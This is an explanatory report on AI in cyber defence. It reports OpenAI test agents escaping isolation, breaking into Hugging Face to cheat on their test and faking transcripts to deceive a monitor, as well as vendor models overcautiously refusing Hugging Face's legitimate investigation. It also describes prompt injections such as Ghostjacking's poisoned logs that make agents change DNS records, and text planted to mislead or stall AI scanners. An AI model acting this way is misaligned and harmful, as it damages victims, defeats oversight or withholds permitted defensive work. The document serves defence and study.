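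Koi Security found another attempt to deceive AI reviewers in a package on npm, the main store of JavaScript libraries. The package imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and access keys. A security project had flagged an early version in February 2024, but npm left the package up and the vulnerability databases never flagged later versions. By December 2025 people had downloaded it 18,988 times, according to The Hacker News (2025). A later version contained a message telling AI readers that the code was legitimate. Koi's AI scanner looks for such messages and flagged the package because of this one. Koi does not know whether the message ever fooled another company's scanner.

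Attackers have also tried to stop the analysis instead of changing its result. The requests for help with weapons mentioned earlier came from a campaign called Hades, which had planted malware in 19 Python packages. They were meant to make a model refuse to read further. Three months after Socket found them, ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) described the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. Another package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its text limit before the malicious part.

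A refusal is easier to deal with than a false verdict because the system can detect it. Zscaler recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. Software that treats "no finding" as "clean" will miss any malicious file the scanner refuses to analyse, but a programmer can correct that with an ordinary rule.

Older methods can also catch malware that gets past an AI reviewer. Socket's researchers called the Hades text "not a magical bypass", since pattern matching and behavioural rules still worked, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. These methods do not always catch other malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program, which the researchers link to North Korea, containing 38 fake system messages that report errors such as a lack of memory, apparently to convince an AI agent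 that its session has broken down. A month after the program was uploaded to VirusTotal, none of the site's engines that inspect files without running them had detected it. Apple's built-in protection did, but only by recognising that exact file. Against a slightly changed copy, an AI reviewer might have been one of the few remaining defences. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the fake messages work.

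Fetterman did measure how well such text works. The best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. If three security firms review a package and each has an independent 35% chance of being misled, the chance that all three miss it is

0.35³ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, and a single firm that catches it can warn everyone else. Friendly Fire is a reason to doubt the independence, since the same material worked on models from two companies. If the three firms' scanners all fail on the same packages, the chance stays close to 35%.

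Fetterman adds that such text always has to be in plain language so that a model can read it, and that defenders can therefore always detect it. This works for the messages in these samples. A simple search will find many of them, and developers of legitimate software have little reason to assure an AI reader that their code is harmless or to ask about nuclear weapons. Detection works much less well for Friendly Fire, whose text was also in plain language. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not find it when asked, and a search broad enough to catch it would flag the documentation of many legitimate projects.

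Criminals tried something similar six weeks before AI Now published its test. In May 2026 Socket found TrapDoor, a campaign of 34 malicious packages in 384 versions that stole cryptocurrency and passwords from developers. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain* (2026), Socket found that the packages contained hidden instructions meant to get AI coding assistants to run supposedly routine security scans that would collect the developer's secrets and send them out. The article does not report whether any assistant followed the instructions. The packages also contained ordinary malware that stole the same kinds of data, so a developer who lost money could not easily have told whether an assistant had contributed to the theft.

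## Response agents tricked into harmful actions

In Friendly Fire, the attacker had to get a malicious program onto the victim's machine. Some agents can do serious damage without one, because their owners let them change firewalls, accounts and network settings.

In August 2026, researchers from the Israeli startup Tenet Security demonstrated Ghostjacking, an attack on such an agent, at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. The target organisation used Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to its customers' websites. The attack, described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, begins with a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks. The firewall logs the request word for word, including text that the attacker has disguised as a finding from a security scanner. Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent accepts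 the finding and changes the organisation's DNS records, the public entries that direct its web and email traffic, to fix the supposed problem. The new entries point to the attacker's domain, and the agent reports the problem as resolved.

The attack worked in nine of ten laboratory runs against Anthropic's Claude Code. It lets the attacker redirect the organisation's web traffic and email, while the analyst sees a blocked request and a reassuring report.

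Tenet also attacked agents through Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports from their customers' software. Websites submit these reports with keys that are often visible in the page's code, so a stranger can submit a fake error. In the Datadog version, Claude Code ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud passwords. In the Sentry version, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent relied on Seer's conclusion and ran the fix, although the only evidence for it was the attacker's report.

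### How much the demonstration proves

Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it benefits if the danger looks large. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but the Cloudflare attack also requires an agent that can read the logs and change the settings. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet found 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

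Nine successes in ten runs are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in Shah's test with cloud logs. Tenet's preparation may explain part of the difference. It had one AI agent design an attack on another, and each refusal by the target revealed what wording it would accept. Anthropic's newer models resist prompt injection much better in benchmarks, so nine in ten may overstate the risk for an up-to-date agent. But Friendly Fire worked unchanged on newer models than the one it was written for.

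Tenet told all three companies about its findings in June. Sentry had already declined to fix the root cause of an earlier version of the attack, calling it "technically not defensible", and had added a filter for one specific piece of text, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Tenet reports that the platforms accept they cannot fix the problem on their side. Neither Cloudflare nor Datadog seems to have replied publicly. Cloudflare knows about the general problem, since its *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes customers' scripts containing text meant to mislead its own AI reviewers. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop.

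Sentry has a reasonable case, because its service exists to accept error reports from any visitor's browser and it cannot see what a customer's agent does with them. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, largely accepts this in an interview with TechSpective (2026), but thinks the industry needs to agree on who is responsible for what, as it eventually did for cloud computing.

Customers can tell an agent not to trust what its tools return, but when Tenet tried this, the agents ran the malicious code anyway. According to Sternberg, an agent that finds a plausible problem reasons its way to the fix and treats it as the result of its own investigation, so the warning about outside data never seems to apply. Tags that marked log fields as untrusted did reduce some of the errors in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, but such warnings are weak protection for an agent that can change DNS records.

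Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to catch a tricked agent, because the agent uses access that its owner has granted. Permissions usually belong to the account and don't describe the agent's task. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, calls an agent hijacked when something it reads leads it to act outside its task, even if the user's account permits every action. For example, a user might ask an agent why a job in one project failed, and a planted log might lead the agent to open files from the user's other project. The system may record only that the user opened permitted files. Similarly, Tenet's agent had permission to edit DNS records, but its task was to review blocked requests.

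### Agents that act before they check

Tenet tested whether an attacker could cause one particular harmful action, while *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often response agents take wrong actions in general. In its simulator, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The defending agent reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain planted text. It has 15 steps to investigate, isolate computers, block domains, reset accounts and file a report. The attack continues unless the agent contains it.

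In January 2026, Barnes published results for four models on 40 incidents each.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Actions that followed a check of trusted evidence | Steered by planted text fitted to the context | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% | 3.45 |
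| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% | 2.37 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against harmless computers, domains or accounts. GPT-5.2 typically took its first containment action at the fourth step, and Sonnet 4.5 at the tenth or eleventh. An incident counts as containing a wrong action even if the agent made only one mistake, so the error rate is lower when counted by action, at roughly 30%.

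An agent counted as steered by planted text if it used something from that text, such as a domain name that appeared nowhere else, in one of its own commands. Planted text that gave blunt commands steered agents in at most 7% of cases, while text that fitted the context did so in 15% to 25%. With 40 incidents per model, most of the percentages have a margin of error of about 15 points. The difference in wrong actions between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 could be.

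### What the OpenSec score leaves out

The agent's overall score increases with each fact about the attack that it identifies correctly. The agent gains 1 point for each correct containment action and loses 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a limit for each category. It also loses 2 points each time planted text steers it, and 0.1 for every step.

Suppose that an agent thinks a computer is under attack with probability p. Leaving aside the small charge for each step, isolating the computer changes its score on average by

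p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 = 1.5p − 0.5,

which is positive whenever p is above one third. The agent therefore gains by isolating a computer that is probably harmless. Once it reaches the limit on penalties, further wrong actions cost it only the steps they take.

The score also has no penalty for failing to contain an attack. The agent only misses the chance to earn a point, even if the attacker gets away with the data. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 incidents, although all 40 involved a real attack. It also took the fewest wrong actions, so a SOC that chose a model on that basis would pick it. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest overall score, even though it took a wrong action in nearly two thirds of its incidents.

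Barnes deliberately left out the penalty for delay, planning to add it after agents had learned to choose the right targets. Barnes also warns that the total score is not enough to decide whether an agent is ready for use. A small model that Barnes trained with these scores still took a wrong action in 70% of incidents and filed a report in only 25%.

All four models are now out of date. *SecRespond*, a benchmark from July 2026, gave 23 newer models disk images from ten compromised cloud machines, along with alerts and scan results. It reports that the agents reliably found problems that an alert pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and repaired everything on any of the ten machines. These results suggest that newer agents still miss a lot, but the benchmark measures thoroughness, so it cannot show whether they isolate fewer harmless machines.

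### Two opposite harms

An attacker may want an agent to stand down so that an intrusion can continue, or to shut off its owner's systems. In the second case, the attacker doesn't need a way to damage the systems directly, because the agent does it for them. The SANS warning about attackers who get all of a company's accounts disabled concerned this second harm. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) also lists it among an attacker's goals and describes it as especially harmful in operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes, where a wrong response could trip a relay or stop a controller.

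A SOC can make an agent more or less cautious by changing the level of confidence required before it acts. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 machines, 50 of which are under attack. Suppose also that a missed attack costs $50,000, wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $1,000, and wrongly isolating a factory server costs $500,000. The table shows the total cost if the machines are all laptops or all factory servers, using invented but plausible error counts.

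| How sure the agent must be | Attacks missed | Harmless machines isolated | Total cost, laptops | Total cost, factory servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 20 | $120,000 | $10.1 million |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | $408,000 | $4.4 million |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |

The agent should act readily on laptops and cautiously on servers. More generally, if M is the cost of a missed attack and W the cost of a wrong isolation, acting is cheaper on average when the probability of an attack is above

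W / (W + M).

For the factory servers this is about 91%. If a missed attack on a factory could cost $5 million, the figure would fall to about 9%, and the 20% setting would be the cheapest in the table. Systems that are expensive to shut down may also be expensive to lose, so a cautious agent is not automatically the right choice for critical infrastructure.

These costs are for ordinary errors, but an attacker can also plant evidence. Raising the threshold for isolating a machine makes it harder to trick the agent into isolating a harmless machine, but easier to trick it into leaving one that is under attack online. In this example, the agent starts with a 5% chance that a harmless machine is under attack, or odds of 1 to 19. To get the machine isolated, false evidence must multiply those odds by 4.75 if the threshold is 20%, or by 171 if it is 90%. If a machine is under attack and the agent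 is 99% sure of it, a false explanation must divide the odds by 396 to keep the machine online at the 20% threshold, but by only 11 at the 90% threshold. The product of the two factors is 1,881 at every threshold. A SOC can therefore protect itself against both kinds of deception only by making evidence harder to forge, or by limiting what the agent can do regardless of how sure it is.

### Taking away permissions

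The simplest limit is to let the agent read but not act. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends this for agents that read logs and alerts. It also recommends giving each agent its own account with minimal permissions and having a person approve high-impact changes. An agent without write access could not have changed the DNS records, but it could still have recommended the change to an analyst, who might have trusted it. The SOC would also lose the kind of automatic containment that worked at QNET.

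Koutidis and colleagues restrict the agent to a fixed list of actions. It can block an address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user or run a script that the SOC has prepared. The language model picks an action and a target. An ordinary program then checks that the target has the right form, such as a correctly formatted address, and writes the command. Text planted by an attacker can influence the model's choice but cannot add a new command. Changing DNS records is not on the list, so this design would have stopped the Cloudflare attack unless the SOC had prepared a script to change them.

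The attacker can still try to influence which action the model chooses and its target. For example, the address of the company's own network gateway also has the right form, and blocking it could cut off the whole office. The researchers acknowledge this gap. They argue that the design suits critical infrastructure but have not tested it there.

They also placed an AI filter around the model to catch planted instructions. The filter recognised 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. They made most of the hostile inputs by embedding harmful requests from general collections in log entries. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter would catch Ghostjacking, whose text looks like a genuine finding.

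The filter raised the median time for a model call from 0.3 to 14 seconds. One delay of that length would hardly have mattered at QNET, where containment took 128 seconds, but an agent that makes ten calls during an investigation would take over two minutes longer. Screening inputs first with a smaller model cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the hostile inputs.

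### Checking where a target came from

A fixed list does not show whether an attacker supplied the target, so Nguyen proposes a provenance check. An ordinary program splits each log entry into fields and marks which ones are trustworthy. The model then reads the entry and proposes an action, such as blocking an address. Before the action is carried out, another program checks that every detail of it came from a trusted field. It refuses the action if any detail came from free text, even if the model has repeated that text in its reasoning.

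For example, the agent could block the address that a firewall recorded for a request, but not one that an attacker had written into the browser's name. In Ghostjacking, the attacker's domain appeared only in text the attacker had written, so this check should also prevent the DNS change.

Nguyen tested the idea on a working detection system with one model and eight attack scenarios. Without defences, the attacker hijacked the agent in three scenarios, and in one of them the agent blocked the network gateway. With the full defence, the attacker succeeded in none. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because three hijackings placed at random among the 16 trials would all fall in the undefended eight one time in ten. A better reason to expect it to work is that the check does not depend on the model's judgement.

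The check depends on trusted fields being a good guide to what should happen. An attacker could take over a computer that belongs to an important customer and attack from there. The firewall would correctly record the customer's address, and the agent could respond to this real attack by blocking the customer, as the attacker wanted. The check also has nothing to examine when planted text persuades an agent to take no action.

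### Limits on scope: Agent-Lock

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presented at a workshop in February 2026, describes Agent-Lock, which combines a provenance check with limits on which systems an agent may disrupt and how often. Agent-Lock treats the agent as an untrusted operator that can only propose actions.

Agent-Lock first removes text that looks like instructions from log fields that outsiders can write. The agent must then submit each proposal in a fixed form, with the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. A separate program compares the proposal with the company's own records and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. Several rules guide that decision:

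- The agent may never shut down or isolate the most critical systems, such as the servers that check every login. If a machine is missing from the company's records, Agent-Lock treats it as critical.
- A disruptive action on other important systems needs evidence from a sufficiently trusted source.
- The agent may not disconnect the systems that the SOC needs for monitoring and logins, even through a series of steps that are harmless individually.
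- If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, a person has to decide on the next one.

Addington tested Agent-Lock's checks on single proposals with 50 artificial incidents, running each five times, but did not test its checks on series of actions. In the cases that contained planted instructions or false evidence against the company's own machines, GPT-4 took a harmful or wrong action 22% of the time without Agent-Lock and never with it. Agent-Lock slightly reduced the share of real threats that the agent handled correctly, from 98% to 94%. The checks took 54 milliseconds on average.

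The provenance check seems to have provided much of the protection. When Addington switched it off, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded, compared with none when it was on. The exact figures deserve little weight, though, because it is hard to see why an agent with most of its protections would do so much worse than the 22% for an agent with none. GPT-4 was also nearly three years old by then.

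Addington also proves that a manipulated log entry cannot make the agent disrupt a critical system, because the rule blocks such actions whatever the logs contain. The proof assumes that the company has labelled its critical systems correctly and that the attacker cannot change the labels.

However, the agent is not allowed to isolate a login server even when an intruder has taken it over. It also can't isolate an unregistered laptop that an intruder connects, since Agent-Lock treats unknown machines as critical. The rule prevents harmful isolations but leaves more real attacks uncontained, so a SOC that uses it needs another quick way to contain attacks on protected machines. An attacker can also exploit the limit on the number of actions by staging several small incidents to use up the allowance, so that containment of the real one must wait for a person.

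The provenance check can also change over time, because Agent-Lock learns how much to trust each source. Write τ for that trust, from 0 to 1, and η for the speed of learning. After evidence from the source has proved reliable, the new value is

τ′ = (1 − η)τ + η.

After a source gives unreliable evidence, the trust in it falls from τ to (1 − η)τ. Suppose that η is 0.1 and an attacker can write to a source with a trust of 0.2. If the attacker supplies accurate evidence 14 times, perhaps by exposing machines they no longer need, the trust rises above 0.8. If that passes the threshold, the agent can act on false evidence from the same source. Addington proves that learning cannot endanger the most critical systems and that bad evidence only tightens the check, but neither result rules out this attack on other systems. A fixed upper limit on the trust of any field that strangers can write to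 would rule it out.

### Limits on what the agent may close

The remedies so far mainly restrict harmful actions. An agent that wrongly closes an alert needs a different limit, and Canale (2026) tested one in November in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. The experiments simulated 26 types of attack on a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. A language model that could close alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also erased 31% to 44% of the attacks, leaving analysts with no alert about them. It erased more when the attacker put false explanations in fields the attacker controlled.

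One safeguard let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the calculated risk was not too high. This recovered about a third of the erased attacks, but attackers who adapted their explanations still got through. Canale then had an ordinary program screen alerts before the model saw them. The program combined signals from many logs into a risk score for each person, device or service, and sent every alert with a score of 0.9 or more to an analyst. Google's Gemini 4 could close only the remaining alerts.

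In the first three simulations, 61% of all attacks reached analysts through the complete system, with 5.8 false alarms a day. About 80% of the attacks it detected would have reached an analyst whatever Gemini decided. Gemini removed none of the 25 attacks that were left to its decision. An attacker who adapted to the system targeted seven of those 25 and failed each time, but seven attempts are few, and an attacker with a one-in-three chance of success on each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

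In three new simulations, the system kept 57% of the attacks and Gemini erased four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. This matters more, because a rule about closing alerts can't help when an attack never raises one. Canale also calls the simulation favourable because it records every system completely. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, the pipelines found activity by a team of simulated attackers only once.

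## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the case for delegating

Most of the evidence so far supports leaving fewer decisions to AI. The best argument for delegating more comes from an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems, and the company relied on AI to detect them and work out what they had done.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped the test environment and looked for material that would help them cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging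 Face. They carried out the investigation for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the company timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The count includes steps the agents took elsewhere on their way to Hugging Face and excludes any that investigators could not recover.

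The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. This was probably due more to the agents' narrow goal than to Hugging Face's defences. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the intruder tested destructive commands in a mode that checks whether they would work but does not carry them out.

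### A warning that came too late

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with first detecting the intrusion. A language model triages the company's security records, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. According to SANS, each of the early probes was too weak on its own to be worth escalating.

A calculation shows why combining them matters. Suppose that the odds of an attack on a given day are 1 to 10,000, and that a certain kind of probe is 1.5 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. One probe raises the odds to 1.5 to 10,000, so an analyst would sensibly close the alert. If 30 probes arrive and each counts as independent evidence, the odds become

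1.5^30 / 10,000 ≈ 19 to 1,

which is a 95% chance of an attack. A program can keep such a tally across thousands of records. An analyst who opens one alert at a time will probably never see the pattern.

Even so, Hugging Face responded slowly. The agents first ran their own commands on one of its servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of connected servers. The company locked them out on Monday, about 45 hours after the first command. By then the attack was already fading. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on Sunday, probably because an outside process shut them down.

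Accounts differ on the reason for the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the AI connected the signals but the alert never reached the staff on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools picked up the activity, but that nothing combined their signals or raised the priority during the attack. In both accounts, automated systems recorded signs of the break-in but people did not hear about it in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes, including at weekends.

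OpenAI took longer still. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned it about agents' behaviour in an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the activity to the right test and decided that they did not need to stop it. After a second alert, on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline and tightened its security, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI stopped the test only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and did not discover until the following day that its own agents might be responsible. Human decisions are therefore not a reliable safeguard either, even when the people making them have an accurate alert.

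### The argument from speed and volume

Containment is most useful before an attacker gets what they came for. If a defender needs D hours to detect and contain an attack, and the attacker needs T hours to reach their goal, the defender must keep

D < T.

At Hugging Face, D was about 45 hours, measured from the first command, and the agents gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after that command. At QNET, Microsoft's Defender isolated the infected computer in 128 seconds.

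When attacks are fast, an AI that makes many mistakes can protect a company better than a perfect analyst who responds too late. Suppose an AI misses 40% of attacks and contains the rest within minutes. It would stop 60% of attacks that take 13 hours, while an analyst who needed 45 hours would stop none. The AI's drawbacks include isolating machines by mistake, but a company that waits for a person suffers the damage from every attack that succeeds in the meantime. That damage may be severe in infrastructure, where recovery can be slow.

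The volume of actions is a separate problem. According to noze, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute over the whole day. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the campaign's 17,600 actions would need about 293 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that a capable person could have found the same flaws, but that agents test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave defenders far more evidence to interpret.

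Independent tests suggest that such attacks will become easier. According to Tech Trenches, the UK AI Security Institute found that the average number of attack steps a model completed on a fixed computing budget rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both models are now out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that one full attempt at the institute's 32-step simulated attack costs about £65. A human expert would need 14 to 20 hours for the same attack.

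Meanwhile, defenders have become slower to fix known software flaws. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Tech Trenches also cites, found that the median time rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. On this evidence, the realistic alternative to a fallible AI defender may be no timely defence. The AI Now Institute drew the opposite conclusion from Friendly Fire.

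The case for delegating is stronger for detection and triage than for automatic containment. Thirteen hours is a short time for an intrusion of this size, but long enough for a person to act. A responder called on Saturday evening could have started cutting off the agents' access that night, so Hugging Face's new alerts may have fixed the worst of the delay without giving an AI any power to act. Attacks that take minutes would be different, because nobody can wake up, read the evidence and decide that quickly.

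Autonomous attacks are not yet common. Fortune (2026) describes the Hugging Face intrusion as one of a small number on record, along with a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig called the first to run without human involvement. According to Tech Trenches, the security firm Mandiant found that most intrusions in 2025 resulted from human and organisational failures. A company that cannot afford both to fix known flaws and to buy an AI defender may benefit more from fixing the flaws.

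Defenders who do adopt AI may still not keep pace with attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, warns that running the best models across everything an organisation owns may become unaffordable, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Extra computing power may also help attackers more than defenders. According to Tech Trenches, *Beyond Success Rate* found that models got better at hacking puzzles when they had more computing power for each one, while success in security operations centre (SOC) investigations depended more on using tools in a disciplined way and finding the right records.

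### How much AI adds

Hugging Face estimates that its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. They rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The estimate is plausible, but no second team did the same work without AI for comparison.

Wijk and colleagues give a more detailed account of their own experience. They had six days at OpenAI to study 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, along with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it provided roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which they spent on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material. They write that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

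However, the AI analysts made mistakes and poor judgements that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. They still had to accept many of the AI analysts' conclusions, because their reports alone came to well over a thousand pages and the investigators could check only a sample.

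An experiment with labelled attacks allows a fairer comparison for triage. The safest agent design that Tsegai and colleagues tested wrongly closed 3.1% of 225 attack alerts, or about seven. In Prophet Security's survey, organisations left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. A team that left 28% of alerts unopened at random would miss about 63 of the 225. Real teams try to open the most serious alerts first, but they also misjudge some of the alerts they open. The comparison is rough and covers only ordinary errors, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a careful triage agent could help an overstretched SOC.

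### Models that refused to read the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion using leading commercial models, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. It had to give them large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A request to take apart an attacker's program reads much the same whether it comes from the attacker or the victim, so a filter that checks only the text can't reliably distinguish between them.

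Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, it also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the evidence to another company.

A refusal at this stage can leave a company exposed. The intruder had encoded much of what it took, so a simple search of the records found only a quarter of the leaked passwords and keys. The responders found the rest after using GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding. A company that stopped at the simple search could have left the other three quarters usable by the intruder, unless it replaced everything as a precaution.

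The criminals behind Hades had to plant text to make AI reviewers refuse to read their malware. At Hugging Face, ordinary evidence of a serious attack was enough to make the models refuse. The responders could at least see the refusals and find another model.

AI companies address this problem by giving vetted security teams access to less restricted models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions such programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. Applying takes time that a company under attack may not have, and SANS warns that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises teams not to assume their tools will accept real attack material.

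Tech Trenches points out that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to follow this advice, because running models is its business. A hospital or a water company would have to find the hardware, connect the model to its own logs, alerts and accounts, and make sure staff could use it at three in the morning.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, unlike a private one, so an attacker who knows which model a company uses can practise on an identical copy without raising an alert, as Skylight did with Cylance. This hardly mattered in July, because the intruder could not have known that Hugging Face would turn to GLM-5.2. It would matter more for a company that used the same open model every day to triage its alerts.

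### Whether the intruder tried to fool the AI

The agents are not known to have tried to mislead Hugging Face's AI triage. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often thought about getting past automated checks, but the examples they give are of simpler checks, such as a scanner that rejected files containing passwords and a filter that blocked suspicious network addresses. The agents rarely thought about hiding from people. In the cases closest to deception, they described malicious changes as something routine, such as temporary diagnostics, which could mislead a human or an AI reader.

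The records were still confusing. SANS describes them as full of the agents' own musings and test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face's analysis agents coped with this clutter, which is a point in their favour. But confusing material is easier to handle than material designed to mislead a particular model.

The agents tried to deceive an AI model that they believed would read the transcripts of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in this, and in 96 transcripts the agents had succeeded in faking the record of a command or its result, though only in small tests. OpenAI was not using any such model. The agents apparently made no effort to deceive the AI that was examining Hugging Face's security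 records.

The most likely explanation is that they did not know about the triage model or had no reason to care about it. Hugging Face has now disclosed that it uses one, so a future intruder could prepare for it, and experiments on related systems suggest that preparation would help. According to Tech Trenches, Cloudflare tested seven models in 18,400 calls and found that a small amount of deceptive text in malicious code could mislead them. When the code contained more than a thousand misleading comments, some of the models caught about as much malicious code as they normally did, because the repetition revealed the deception.

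The investigation also depended on the intruder's records. Hugging Face recovered much of its evidence from a machine that the agents had used as a base, and checked those records against its own logs. This check was valuable because the agents had shown that they could falsify a transcript. Wijk and colleagues also worried about relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, because it had powered some of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

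The Hugging Face intrusion was also one that the defenders noticed, and those are the attacks that get studied. After the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and initially found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Tech Trenches reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. The break-ins came to light because Anthropic had kept records of the runs and checked them, and a criminal would not do that for a victim.

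The intrusion therefore shows that AI can help against an attacker who ignores it. The earlier figure of 60% of attacks stopped assumes that attackers do nothing to influence which ones the AI misses. If an attacker can find an approach that the AI reliably misjudges, the figure for that attacker falls towards zero. A company that had added the AI to its other defences would then be about as well protected as before, but one that had replaced its analysts or older detection rules with the AI would be less protected and have fewer ways of finding that out.

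SANS also recommends scattering fake passwords, accounts and servers around a network. No employee has a reason to use them, so any use is a strong sign of an intruder, whatever explanation the intruder has left in the logs. This method does not require a model to judge what an attacker has written. SANS adds that AI agents cannot easily tell these decoys from real systems.

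## Forged sensor readings in power grids and water plants

An intruder who controls a computer can write almost anything into its logs, but readings from a physical process are harder to forge convincingly because they have to agree with each other. If a pump is filling a tank, the water level should rise at a rate that matches the flow. Power grids and water plants therefore have a check that an office network lacks. A detector can compare the dozens or hundreds of readings from their operational technology (OT) with a model of how the process normally behaves.

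Attackers have already forged sensor readings. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, replayed recordings of normal readings to operators at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it sabotaged the centrifuges. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes Stuxnet as changing the speed of the centrifuges and forging the reported readings to hide the change.

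### Comparing readings with a model

Write z for the list of readings and ẑ for the readings that the model predicts. The difference between them is called the residual, and the detector raises an alarm if its size exceeds a threshold τ:

‖z − ẑ‖ > τ.

The threshold cannot be zero, because every meter has some error and every model is an approximation. The model may be a set of equations that engineers already know or a neural network trained on months of normal operation.

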